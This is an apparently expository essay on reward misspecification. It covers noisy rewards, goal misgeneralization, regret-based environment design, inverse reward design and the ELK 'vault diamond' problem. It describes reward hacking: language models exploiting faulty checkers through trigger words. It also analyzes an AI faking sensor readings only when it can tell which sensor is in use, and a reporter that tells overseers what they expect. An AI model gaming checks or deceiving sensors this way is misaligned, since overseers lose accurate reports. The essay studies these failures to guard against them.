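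For a fixed policy, finding the most harmful adversary is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward reversed. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) uses this method to train the adversary, alternating with training the policy. The result depends heavily on *B*(*s*), the set of observations the adversary can choose from. If the set contained every possible picture of the vault, the adversary could show the same one every night, and the best policy would ignore the camera. If it contains only slight changes to each picture, training prepares the policy for those but may not help it handle a frozen feed.

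### When less noise helps

In January 2025, Zewe reported in *New training approach could help AI agents perform better in uncertain conditions* (MIT News) that agents trained in a world with less noise sometimes did better in a noisy world than agents trained in the noisy one. The noise was not the kind that faulty sensors produce, so the result is not an argument against training with them.

In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) added noise to the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after an action. In their noisy versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, the game occasionally jumped to a position that the normal rules would not allow. The agents still saw the true state, and the reward rule stayed the same. The study covered 60 game variants, with results averaged over 500 agents. In several cases, agents trained without this noise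 beat agents trained with it, even when the test included the noise. When the agents trained without noise lost, the situations the two groups had explored in training usually differed more.

The finding is therefore about how easily an agent learns a game and does not directly concern cameras or rewards. It may still be a reason to start with few faults and add more later, similar to how automatic domain randomization widened its ranges. The main experiments used small games and simple algorithms that store a value for each state and action.

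### Random errors in the reward

Now suppose the faulty sensor fills in the register. After a failure, it wrongly records a 1 with probability *a*, the false-positive rate. After a success, it wrongly records a 0 with probability *b*, the false-negative rate. A policy that achieves the outcome with probability *p* earns on average

*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a* = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*p*.

If *a* + *b* is below 1, policies that succeed more often still earn a higher average reward. At exactly 1, every policy earns the same average reward, and above 1, policies that succeed more often earn less. With *a* = *b* = 0.1, a policy that succeeds 70% of the time earns an average of 0.66, and one that succeeds 50% of the time earns 0.50. The errors shrink the gap between them from 0.20 to 0.16, which slows learning, but training still favors the more successful policy.

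Wang, Liu and Li showed how to remove the bias in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018). If the error rates are known, their algorithm replaces a recorded 1 with (1 − *a*)/(1 − *a* − *b*) and a recorded 0 with −*a*/(1 − *a* − *b*). For *a* = *b* = 0.1, these are 1.125 and −0.125. The average is then correct both after a success, 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1, and after a failure, 0.1 × 1.125 − 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.

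Wang and colleagues proved that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, still finds the best policy with these corrected rewards. The correction makes individual rewards more variable, and the paper's upper bound on the amount of experience needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *a* − *b*)². This factor is about 1.6 when both error rates are 0.1 and 25 when both are 0.4.

The correction also matters for tasks of variable length, where the ranking argument can fail even if *a* + *b* is below 1. In the pole-balancing game CartPole, an agent earns 1 for each step until the pole falls or 200 steps have passed. The researchers changed some of these rewards to −1. At a 70% error rate, an average step is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the agent earns the most reward by letting the pole fall quickly. One algorithm, DQN, scored 17 with the noisy rewards and 186 with the corrected ones.

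When the error rates are unknown, the method estimates them. It collects repeated rewards for the same state and action and treats the most common value as the true one, which raised DQN's score to 189. On five Atari games with a 30% error rate, the method improved PPO's average score by 81%, although two of the games showed no gain. But taking the most common value only works if errors are in the minority for every state and action. If a camera mistakes a certain fake for a success nine times out of ten, the method will count the fake as a success.

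*The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the approach to continuous rewards and to noise that changes which policy is best. Both methods assume that the chance of an error depends only on the true reward. Some assumption of this kind is necessary because unrestricted corruption can mislead any agent, as Everitt and colleagues had already proved.

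### Three sensors and a fake

A system that can act on its sensors breaks this assumption. Suppose the designers randomly choose a camera, a scale or a guard's inspection each night to fill in the register. All three have error rates of 10%, and honest work saves the diamond 70% of the time. The system can also put up a picture of the diamond and let thieves take the real one. The picture fools the camera 90% of the time, but the scale and the guard pass it only 10% of the time, which is their usual false-positive rate.

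| Policy | Reward with camera | Reward with scale | Reward with guard | Average reward | Diamond saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work every night | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 70% |
| Fake every night | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0% |
| Fake only when the camera is in use | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 47% |

Training with randomly chosen sensors, some of them faulty, deters a system from faking measurements only if the fake fails often enough and the system can't tell which sensor is installed. A system that can tell could limit its faking to sensors where the fake works.

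The share of sensors a fake must fool to earn more than honest work depends on how hard the task is. A fake that fools a fraction *f* of the sensors 90% of the time, and the rest 10% of the time, earns 0.1 + 0.8*f* on average, the same as honest work that succeeds with probability *f*. In the example, where honest work succeeds 70% of the time, the fake would have to fool more than 70% of the sensors to earn more. But if the task were so difficult that honest work succeeded only 30% of the time, honest work would earn 0.34, and a fake that fools one sensor in three would earn more. This is worrying because designers often want to train systems on tasks the systems can't yet do well, and every policy is bad at the start of training.

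Faking can also be the better choice when the system is unsure whether the camera is in use. If it believes that the camera is in use with probability *q*, faking earns 0.1 + 0.8*q* on average, which makes faking the better choice when *q* exceeds 0.7. Sensor dropout rewards a policy for working out which of its sensors to trust. If the same sensors supply the reward, that skill could help it work out when to fake.

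A milder outcome is possible if putting up the picture takes no effort away from guarding the diamond, because a system can then do both every night. It earns about 0.74 without knowing which sensor is in use, and the diamond is as safe as under honest work. Training would leave the system with a habit of faking that does no harm until honest work takes more effort.

### Noisy checkers for language models

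Language models provide the most evidence on reward errors. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a program scores the model's answers, for example by comparing a final answer with an answer key or running tests on code. The usual algorithms sample several answers to the same question and reinforce those that score above their average.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, applied the formula above to this kind of training. Writing *J* for 1 − *a* − *b* and *q* for the share of wrong answers, they found that in an idealized model

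d*q*/d*t* = −η (*J*/σ) *q*²(1 − *q*)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. If *J* is positive, wrong answers die out eventually, and the errors affect only how long it takes. If *J* is negative, they take over. Experiments with a small model writing Python code showed the same change of direction at *J* = 0.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, finds that random errors do mostly just slow learning, with exceptions. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although *J* was still 0.4. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21.4 points with completely random rewards, which the formula cannot explain. Other model families gained little or got worse, and researchers still disagree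 about the cause.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random errors with errors that a model can learn to cause. They trained two models to add and subtract decimals, a task with known answers, and built specific faults into the checker. The table gives the accuracy of single answers after training.

| Checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
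| Always correct | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The two words had different effects because the models behaved differently when they used them. A model that begins with "Certainly" can still work through the sum, so it learned some arithmetic before almost every answer earned full reward and the reward could no longer teach it much. A model that wrote "python" tended to produce code and then make up its output, so rewarding the word trained it to stop working through the sum. The fault also matters only if the model uses the word, and an instruction-tuned model that never wrote "python" during training learned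 normally with the same faulty checker.

One variation resembles the fake that fools only some sensors. The researchers made the checker accept "python" only some of the time, with nothing to indicate when. At 80%, learning was much slower but no longer collapsed completely, and the smaller model got worse for about 100 steps before recovering. At 50%, the models did not exploit the word, and training was almost normal. These results roughly fit the idea that models exploit a fake when it succeeds more often than honest work. An 80% success rate is higher than the models' initial accuracy of about 20% but lower than the accuracy they could eventually reach. However, 50% is also higher than the initial accuracy, so this comparison alone would predict more early exploitation than the researchers found.

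Egashira and colleagues also alternated the faulty checker with a correct one. Using the correct checker on every tenth step was enough to restore most of the learning lost when the faulty one rewarded "Certainly" or approximate answers. For "python", the correct checker was needed on every second step. In most cases the models kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct reasoning, like a system that puts up the picture but also guards the diamond.

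The checkers used in practice make both kinds of error. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers of mathematical answers rarely accept a wrong answer but reject 7 to 14% of right ones on average. Language models used as judges more often err by accepting wrong answers. On one benchmark, such a judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, which gives *J* ≈ 0.50. The formula doesn't cover errors that a model can learn to exploit, so a judge can fail in training even with a *J* that should be good enough. One judge often accepted answers because of their opening words, and 94% of the outputs of the model trained with it became the phrase "Thought Process:".

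False positives do not always become more common during training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined those produced by an existing set of programming tests and found no increase over 800 training steps. The false positives inflated the training reward but did not change accuracy on held-out problems. About half of the programs counted as false positives were in fact correct.

Methods that correct for noisy rewards help less with real checkers than with artificial noise. One that Gupta and Joshi describe raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the checker rejected certain formats, but added only 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers. Neither of the two corrections they review has been tried against errors that a model can exploit. Measuring a checker's error rates beforehand may not help much, because the model's answers change as it improves. In one study outside reinforcement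 learning, the share of wrong answers that a checker caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing them got stronger.

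## Finding environments where the proxy and the outcome come apart

The faulty checkers above taught models bad habits by rewarding wrong answers. A system can also learn the wrong goal from a reward that is always correct, if the proxy goal and the intended one rarely require different behaviour during training. Designers who suspect a particular proxy can manually add situations where the two goals require different behaviour. Otherwise, they can have an algorithm search for such situations.

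### A correct reward and the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated the problem by altering simple video games. In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left end of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. The game generates varied levels, but in training the researchers always put the coin at the right-hand end. When they then put it in random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and often passed the coin on the way. Going right had always led to the coin in training, so even a correct reward did not favour seeking the coin over going right.

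The researchers then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Randomising the coin's position in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour in the test, and doing so in a larger share of levels helped more.

The agent's policy and value network had learned different proxies. The value network predicted high reward at the end wall, and its prediction did not clearly depend on whether a coin was visible. To test whether the policy was also aiming for the wall, the researchers made the wall passable. In all 114 cases in which the agent got that far, it went through the wall and kept going right, although the value network's prediction was highest just before the wall. Examining only the value network would therefore have been misleading about what the agent would do.

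In a second game, a mouse searches a maze for cheese. After training with the cheese always in the upper right corner, the mouse went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner. The mouse did better with larger regions, but it kept using location as a clue until the region was quite large. Heading for the corner remained a good strategy because the cheese moved often but not far, whereas the random coins, though rare, could be anywhere.

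In another version of the maze, the agent could not rely on location to find the goal. It learned to reach a yellow line, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so the choice depended on the biases of the network and the training algorithm.

In the last game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and opening each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it tried to reach the keys shown in its inventory at the top of the screen. Collecting keys was a proxy that had helped the agent open chests in training, and the agent kept pursuing it after it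 stopped being useful.

An agent that fails in a new level may be pursuing the wrong goal, or it may simply be incompetent. To tell these apart, Langosco and colleagues calculated the probability that an agent's path through a small gridworld came from pursuing some goal rather than following fixed rules with no goal. The probability was 0.9999 for an agent that went to the goal's old location and 0.07 for one that got lost when its starting point changed. The method requires a list of possible goals and quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

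Researchers can sometimes find a proxy by reading the policy, before they run any test. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained a policy in the form of a decision tree in a gridworld where the goal and a pool of lava never moved. The tree was simple enough to read, and it showed that the agent had not learned to look for the goal. When the researchers moved the goal or the lava, the agent got stuck. Large neural networks are much harder to read.

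### Levels that distinguish two goals

Moving the coin is an obvious remedy once somebody suspects the agent is just going right. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) looked for a training method that works when the designers don't know the proxy. They call one complete setting of an environment a *level*. In a maze, for example, a level specifies the walls, where the mouse starts and where the cheese is.

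Let *R* be the intended reward, *R̃* the proxy reward and *V*ᴿ(π; θ) the average total reward that policy π earns in level θ under *R*, with later rewards discounted. Then

- θ is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for *R̃* in θ is also optimal for *R* there;
- θ is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for *R̃* in θ falls short of the best possible *V*ᴿ there by more than *C*.

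The word "some" matters for the vault because, on a night with a frozen feed, guarding the diamond and leaving it unguarded are both optimal for the camera goal. As in the earlier example, an unguarded diamond survives half the time, so the frozen night is *C*-distinguishing for any *C* below 0.5. Training on such nights penalizes a system that leaves the diamond unguarded, but not one that has the camera goal and guards the diamond out of habit.

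The regret of a policy in a level, its shortfall from the best policy there, is

*G*ᴿ(π; θ) = max over π′ of *V*ᴿ(π′; θ) − *V*ᴿ(π; θ),

and for a mixture of levels it is the average over the mixture.

### Average reward and worst-case regret

Ordinary training optimizes average reward over a fixed mixture of levels. Suppose total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1, a share α of the training levels is *C*-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. After deployment, the share of *C*-distinguishing levels rises to β. Since training is never perfect, suppose it only guarantees a policy whose average reward is within ε of the maximum.

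Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that if α ≤ ε, at least one policy that meets this standard is optimal for the proxy goal after deployment but falls short of the best intended reward by more than β*C*. Their proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy in every level and, in distinguishing levels, does so in a way that harms the intended goal. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance ε. After deployment, it loses more than *C* in a share β of the levels.

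If the camera feed freezes on 1% of training nights, a policy that leaves the diamond unguarded on those nights loses 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the maximum might well leave this policy in place. If the feed froze every night after deployment, the same policy would lose 0.5 on average.

The theorem shows only that ordinary training can fail in this way. It doesn't establish which of the many acceptable policies a neural network would learn. A network could learn the intended goal without any distinguishing levels if that goal were easier to learn.

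The alternative is to minimize the worst-case regret,

min over π of max over Λ of *G*ᴿ(π; Λ),

where Λ can be any mixture of the possible levels. An adversary chooses the mixture on which the policy's regret is highest. Theorem 2 states that if training comes within ε of this minimum, the policy's average reward is within ε of the best possible under every mixture of these levels, including the one it meets after deployment. The share of distinguishing levels in the original training mixture does not matter.

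The theorem assumes that the policy can see which level it is in, so a single policy can act optimally in every level, and the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on the adversary's worst mixture of levels. Its regret on the deployment mixture is also at most ε, because the adversary could have chosen that mixture.

In the vault, the adversary would show the policy only frozen nights. The policy's regret would then be 0.5 instead of 0.005, so the failure would strongly affect training. If an imperfect adversary always comes within η of the highest regret, one version of the guarantee still holds, with ε + η in place of ε. But the adversary can choose only levels that the designers' simulator can produce, so the theorem doesn't protect against camera faults that nobody has modelled.

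The assumption that the policy can see its level is a serious restriction for work on faulty sensors. Suppose that on some nights a thief comes through one of two doors, and the system can lock only one without knowing which the thief will use. Its best option is to choose at random, which gives a regret of 0.5. Suppose a policy does this but also leaves the diamond unguarded on frozen nights, where its regret is also 0.5. Its worst-case regret is still 0.5, so training that minimizes worst-case regret need not correct it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for such cases, with an added term for the unavoidable regret. In this example the term is 0.5, so the guarantee permits the failure on frozen nights that it was meant to exclude.

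*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem. Once a policy reaches the lowest achievable worst-case regret, the adversary keeps choosing levels where the policy cannot improve further, and learning stops. Their refinement continues to improve the policy on other levels, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a similar approach could repair the guarantee.

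Choosing levels by low reward instead of high regret works badly because the lowest rewards come from unsolvable levels. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in a maze, about 80% of the levels the adversary collected had walls that cut the mouse off from the cheese, compared with 18% of ordinary training levels. The mouse learned little from them and did poorly even when the cheese was in its usual place. An impossible level has zero regret, so selecting for high regret does not favor it.

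### How the search works

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced training on environments that an algorithm designs for high regret. Its method, PAIRED, trains two agents and a level designer together. The designer earns reward for levels in which the second agent does much better than the first. In practice, the level designer is difficult to train. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, instead generated levels at random and kept the useful ones. Their method, *robust prioritized level replay*, keeps a store of levels and repeatedly does one of two things, chosen at random:

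1. It generates new levels, runs the current policy on them and estimates its regret, but does not train on the results. Levels with high enough estimated regret enter the store and push out others.
2. It draws levels from the store, trains the policy on them and updates their regret estimates.

Sampling favours levels with high estimated regret. As *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) describes, it also gives some weight to levels whose estimates are old. Otherwise, a level that the policy has since mastered would keep its high score.

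Jiang and colleagues proved that training on the new levels can move the policy away from the lowest worst-case regret. Training only on levels from the store avoids this. If the process reaches an equilibrium, where neither the policy nor the choice of levels can improve against the other, the policy minimizes worst-case regret, but the process is not guaranteed to reach one.

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) introduced *ACCEL*, which adds a third step. After training on a stored level, ACCEL makes a few small random changes to it, such as adding or removing a wall, and estimates the new level's regret. If the regret is high, it stores the new level too. The method assumes that small changes to a level usually change its regret only a little, so one high-regret level leads to many similar ones.

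All these methods need an estimate of regret, which depends on the reward the best policy would get. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two estimates. The practical one subtracts the policy's current average reward from the highest reward it has received in that level. The other, which they call an *oracle*, computes the best possible reward exactly by solving the maze with a graph algorithm, which is possible only because the mazes are small.

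### Results in three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three games on a 13 × 13 grid, based on games by Langosco and colleagues. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in the training mixture from 0.001% to 10%, also tried 0% and 100%, and tested the agents on distinguishing levels. As a baseline, they trained agents with domain randomization, as in the robot experiments, so these agents saw levels in the same proportions as the mixture.

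| Game | Proxy goal | Share needed with random sampling | Regret-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Go to the top left corner | About 10% | All versions worked at 1%, some below |
| Cheese on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% | Worked at shares where random sampling failed |
| Keys and chests | Collect more keys than needed | About 10% | ACCEL worked at every share above zero with exact regret, but did worse than random sampling with estimated regret |

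Agents that failed still did well in ordinary levels and pursued the proxy competently in the test, so the failures came from goal misgeneralization, not poor learning. With random sampling, the share of levels that had to separate the proxy from the outcome depended on the game. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of levels had already helped a lot, so no single share is safe for every game.

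The results also depended on how the agent's input represented the level. In the dish game, the input marked the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once, which made the dish easier to learn. When the input marked each only once, even random sampling was fairly robust when a small share of training levels put the dish and the cheese in different places. The regret-based methods did similarly well with either kind of input.

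Very rare levels are a problem for replay because it can store only levels it has generated. With the settings in the experiments, a run would generate about three million levels. If 0.001% of them were distinguishing, there would be only about 30 to put in a store of 4,096. ACCEL can make more distinguishing levels from these by changing walls and starting positions. With exact regret, it was robust at every positive share tested, in all three games. In the main experiments, its changes could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so it failed when there were none to start with. When the researchers let it move the cheese freely, it succeeded even without them. The designers then no longer had to supply distinguishing levels, but they still had to let the search vary the cheese's position.

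Regret-based training took almost twice as long, at 80 minutes per run compared with 40 in the two simpler games, because it also has to score levels. Training longer with random sampling did not make up the difference. In the dish game, agents trained on a fixed mixture with 0.1% distinguishing levels gradually stopped misgeneralizing when trained past the usual 200 million steps. With smaller shares, agents trained for 1,500 million steps were still less robust than agents trained with most regret-based methods for 200 million.

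The regret-based agents were not perfectly robust either. When the researchers placed the cheese in 122 different positions in one maze, they found blind spots where an agent that otherwise did well failed to collect it.

The failure in the keys game came from the practical regret estimate. Suppose a level has ten keys and three chests, and the best policy would open all three chests. If the agent has only ever opened one, its highest recorded reward and its current average are both about 1, so its estimated regret is close to zero, although its true regret is about 2. In a level with three keys and ten chests, the agent can also open at most three, but chests are easier to find, so it is more likely to open three by luck. Its highest recorded reward is then about 3, and the estimate rises whenever the agent does worse. ACCEL filled its store with variations of the wrong levels, and this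 flexibility made it perform worse than plain replay.

The same weakness could affect any proxy goal that a policy pursues consistently. If a mouse always goes to the corner, its regret in levels where the cheese is elsewhere can be detected only if it sometimes finds the cheese by accident. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) points out that exact regret can't be computed in complex environments because it requires the best policy. That study instead chose levels by *learnability*, which favours levels that the agent sometimes solves but hasn't mastered. This may speed up learning, but a level in which the agent always follows the proxy and never reaches the goal would score low. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied learnability as a remedy for goal misgeneralization.

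### Asking the designer

The methods so far assume a correct reward and look for a policy that fails to earn it. Another group allows that the designer's reward may be wrong. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), a designer writes a reward for a robot that must reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The designer tests the reward in a world without lava, and so never thinks to penalize lava. The method treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, but as good evidence only for worlds like those the designer had in mind.

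More exactly, it assumes that designers tend to pick rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environments they are looking at. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, write this as

*P*(*w̃* | *w*\*, *M*) ∝ exp(κ · Σᵢ *R*(ξᵢ; *w*\*)).

Here *w*\* is the reward the designer wants, *w̃* is the one the designer wrote, and *M* is the set of environments considered. ξᵢ is the behaviour that *w̃* produces in environment *i*, and *R*(ξᵢ; *w*\*) is the value of that behaviour under *w*\*. κ represents how reliably the designer picks good rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the written one.

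If the environment *M* contains no lava, a reward that penalizes lava and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour, so the written reward gives no reason to prefer either. The robot therefore stays uncertain about lava and plans cautiously, for example by maximizing reward under the worst of the plausible reward functions (*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, 2023). In the experiments, the robot learned to avoid lava even when its designer had not given it a feature for recognizing lava.

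Caution avoids the unfamiliar without finding out whether it is harmful. He and Dragan instead use the uncertainty to decide what to ask:

1. The designer writes a reward that works in a few environments.
2. The algorithm calculates how probable each candidate for the true reward is.
3. It samples new environments and estimates how much the designer's response to each would reduce the uncertainty.
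4. It shows the designer the most informative one. The designer revises the reward to work there, and the process repeats.

A calculation for the vault shows which nights this favours. Suppose the diamond reward and the camera reward are equally likely to be the true reward, the designer chooses between them, and κ = 3. On the last night in the table, a glass copy is on the pedestal, the real diamond is on a shelf out of view, and thieves take whichever of the two the system leaves unguarded.

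| Night | Plan under the diamond reward | Plan under the camera reward | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Guard the diamond | Guard the diamond | 0 bits |
| Frozen feed | Guard the diamond | Leave it unguarded | 0.08 bits |
| Glass copy | Guard the shelf | Guard the copy | 0.72 bits |

An answer that settled the question completely would provide 1 bit of information. The frozen night provides little because a designer who wanted a good picture would have no preference between the two plans. On the night with the glass copy, the plans have opposite effects, and choosing the diamond reward would raise that reward's probability from 50% to 95%.

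He and Dragan tested their method on a simulated car that has to merge into the left lane among other cars and obstacles. The car's reward is a weighted sum of six features, such as speed and distance from other vehicles. In tests with simulated designers, whose true reward the researchers knew, the method led to better rewards than choosing environments at random or choosing the most crowded ones. Some of the most useful environments looked easy, such as a road with only two other vehicles where the current reward made the car crash.

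The researchers then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds. They checked the resulting behaviour for seven kinds of violation, including collisions and leaving the road. Rewards designed with the method's environments led to the fewest violations on average. In several of the environments that the experts rated as the clearest failures, the car passed all seven checks, sometimes by narrowly missing another vehicle. A search that only counted violations would not have found these environments. This was a small study of a simplified task, and the method is not guaranteed to find such cases.

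The algorithm also needs a lot of computation, because it has to plan the car's route for every candidate reward in every candidate environment. Replacing the planning with a full run of reinforcement learning each time would be intractable, according to He and Dragan. They also assume that the environments available during development cover those the car will encounter later.

Designers can sometimes change a robot's working environment instead of its reward. Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan (2026), in *Reducing Goal State Divergence with Environment Design*, look for the smallest set of changes to an environment that brings what a robot achieves closer to what a person expected from the instruction. This removes a situation where the proxy and the outcome differ instead of training on it, and is useful only where designers control the environment.

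### A reward computed from the measurement

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that designers can train on distinguishing levels once they find them, and that the reward in those levels reliably favours the intended goal. They acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases. The second assumption holds in their mazes because the program that gives the reward has access to the cheese's location. In the vault, it holds only if the register follows the diamond itself.

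Suppose the register follows the camera instead, and call this measured reward *R̂*. The adversary can now work only with

*G*(π; θ) = max over π′ of *V*(π′; θ) − *V*(π; θ), with both values computed from *R̂*.

A policy that pursues the camera goal perfectly earns the highest possible *R̂* in every level. Its measured regret is therefore zero even where the camera is wrong, so no adversary can find a level that exposes it.

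Suppose guarding the diamond takes 0.1 units of effort. The diamond policy guards every night, while the camera policy guards only when the feed is live. The table gives each policy's regret.

| Policy and night | Reward from the diamond | Reward from the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond policy, live feed | 0 | 0 |
| Camera policy, live feed | 0 | 0 |
| Diamond policy, frozen feed | 0 | 0.1 |
| Camera policy, frozen feed | 0.4 | 0 |

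When the reward depends on the diamond, the adversary trains the camera policy on frozen nights until it learns to guard. If the reward comes from the camera instead, the adversary trains the diamond policy on frozen nights, and that policy learns to stop guarding. Theorem 2 still holds in the second case, but it now guarantees that the policy earns nearly the highest possible *measured* reward in every level, even where it can do so only by deceiving the camera.

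A reward that is wrong only occasionally could also cause more trouble here than in ordinary training, because the process that makes rare distinguishing levels more common does the same for rare errors in the reward. Suppose the reward depends on the diamond itself in 999 of 1,000 levels, and on a camera that a picture can fool in the other level. Under random sampling, a policy that never uses the picture loses at most 0.001 on average, so it may never learn to use it. Training that favors high-regret levels would repeat that one level until the policy used the picture. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test this, but they suggest that future methods should treat the intended goal as uncertain in rare levels.

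Random errors can distort the practical regret estimate in a different way. If the best possible policy saves the diamond on 70% of nights, the highest reward on record will soon be 1, but the average can't exceed 0.7. The estimate then stays at 0.3 or more even when the policy has nothing left to learn, and the adversary may keep returning to levels where the result depends mostly on luck.

He and Dragan's kind of search avoids part of this problem because it looks for disagreement between possible rewards rather than measuring regret under a single one. It could propose the night with the glass copy even if the current reward came entirely from the camera, as long as the diamond reward was among its candidates. But the designer then has to know where the real diamond is. This was easy in the driving experiments because the simulator showed every car's position. A designer who saw only the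 vault's camera image would approve of guarding the copy, and the algorithm would become more confident in the camera reward.

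## Adding, hiding and randomly placing sensors

A designer who can't spot the glass copy on camera could add sensors, such as a second camera or a scale under the pedestal. Some researchers have also proposed hiding sensors from the AI, or placing them at random, so that it can't prepare for them.

### How much extra sensors help

Suppose that after a theft, each of five sensors still indicates a diamond 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five are wrong in 0.1⁵ of thefts, or once in 100,000. If the errors share a cause, such as the AI taking over a computer that relays all five readings, all five are wrong once in ten thefts.

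Most real sets of sensors lie somewhere in between. Let *c* be the probability that a shared cause fools every sensor at once, and keep each sensor's total error rate at 10%. If the remaining errors are independent, the probability that all *n* sensors are wrong is

*c* + (1 − *c*) · ((0.1 − *c*)/(1 − *c*))ⁿ.

With *c* = 0.01, all five sensors are wrong in about 1 in 100 thefts, a thousand times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Adding five more sensors barely lowers this rate, because the shared cause accounts for nearly all of it, but moving one sensor to a separate circuit would lower it much more.

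Placing sensors randomly is one way to make their errors more independent. A picture that looks right from 30% of the positions in the room fools three randomly placed cameras 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time. This assumes the AI can't find the cameras before it puts up the picture. A glass copy that looks right from every side would still fool all three.

These error rates also assume that nobody chose the plan for its effect on the sensors. The AI in the vault searches through many plans for one whose results look good. Among a million plans that lose the diamond, about ten would fool all five sensors even if the errors were independent. The AI may still choose a plan that keeps the diamond safe, but that is less likely if such plans are rare or hard to carry out.

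Christiano and colleagues also thought it dangerous for people to have to keep installing sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it. They wanted to get the missing information from the AI itself instead.

### Two ways to answer a question

One part of their AI, the *predictor*, forecasts the camera's video for each plan. A second part, the *reporter*, uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK, is the problem of training the reporter to answer truthfully, even about things people can't see for themselves.

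A truthful reporter, which Christiano and colleagues call the *direct translator*, converts the predictor's description of the world into human terms. The predictor might record what is at every point in space, for example, while a person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The direct translator finds the diamond's coordinates and works out which of these descriptions fits. The *human simulator* instead works out what a person would conclude from the planned actions and the predicted video.

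People can label the training examples reliably only when they understand what happened, so the designers might use nights when a weak AI ran the vault and any tampering was obvious. The two reporters then score equally well in training, as before, and give different answers only when a stronger AI finds a plan that people would misjudge.

### A hidden sensor

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a contest for ELK solutions that received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes. One of the winners, John Maxwell, also suggested several ways to use extra sensors. Paul Christiano replied to these and similar ideas in the center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*.

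Maxwell's simplest idea is a held-out sensor:

1. Train the AI using only the camera.
2. Install a second sensor, such as a scale, on a closed circuit that is missing from the AI's model of the vault.
3. Check the scale in secret to see whether the AI really guards the diamond.

An AI that has learned to fool the camera has no reason to fool a scale it has no information about. Maxwell acknowledged that the check could fail if the AI's model came to include the scale. This becomes more likely if the designers look at the scale repeatedly while developing the AI, because each change they make in response carries some information about the scale. Machine learning researchers have the same problem when they use test data too often.

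Christiano considered a variant in which the people who label the reporter's training examples also see the scale. Suppose a picture covers the lens on some training nights while the scale reads zero, so people label the diamond as gone. A reporter that simulates a person looking only at the camera mislabels these nights, so training removes it.

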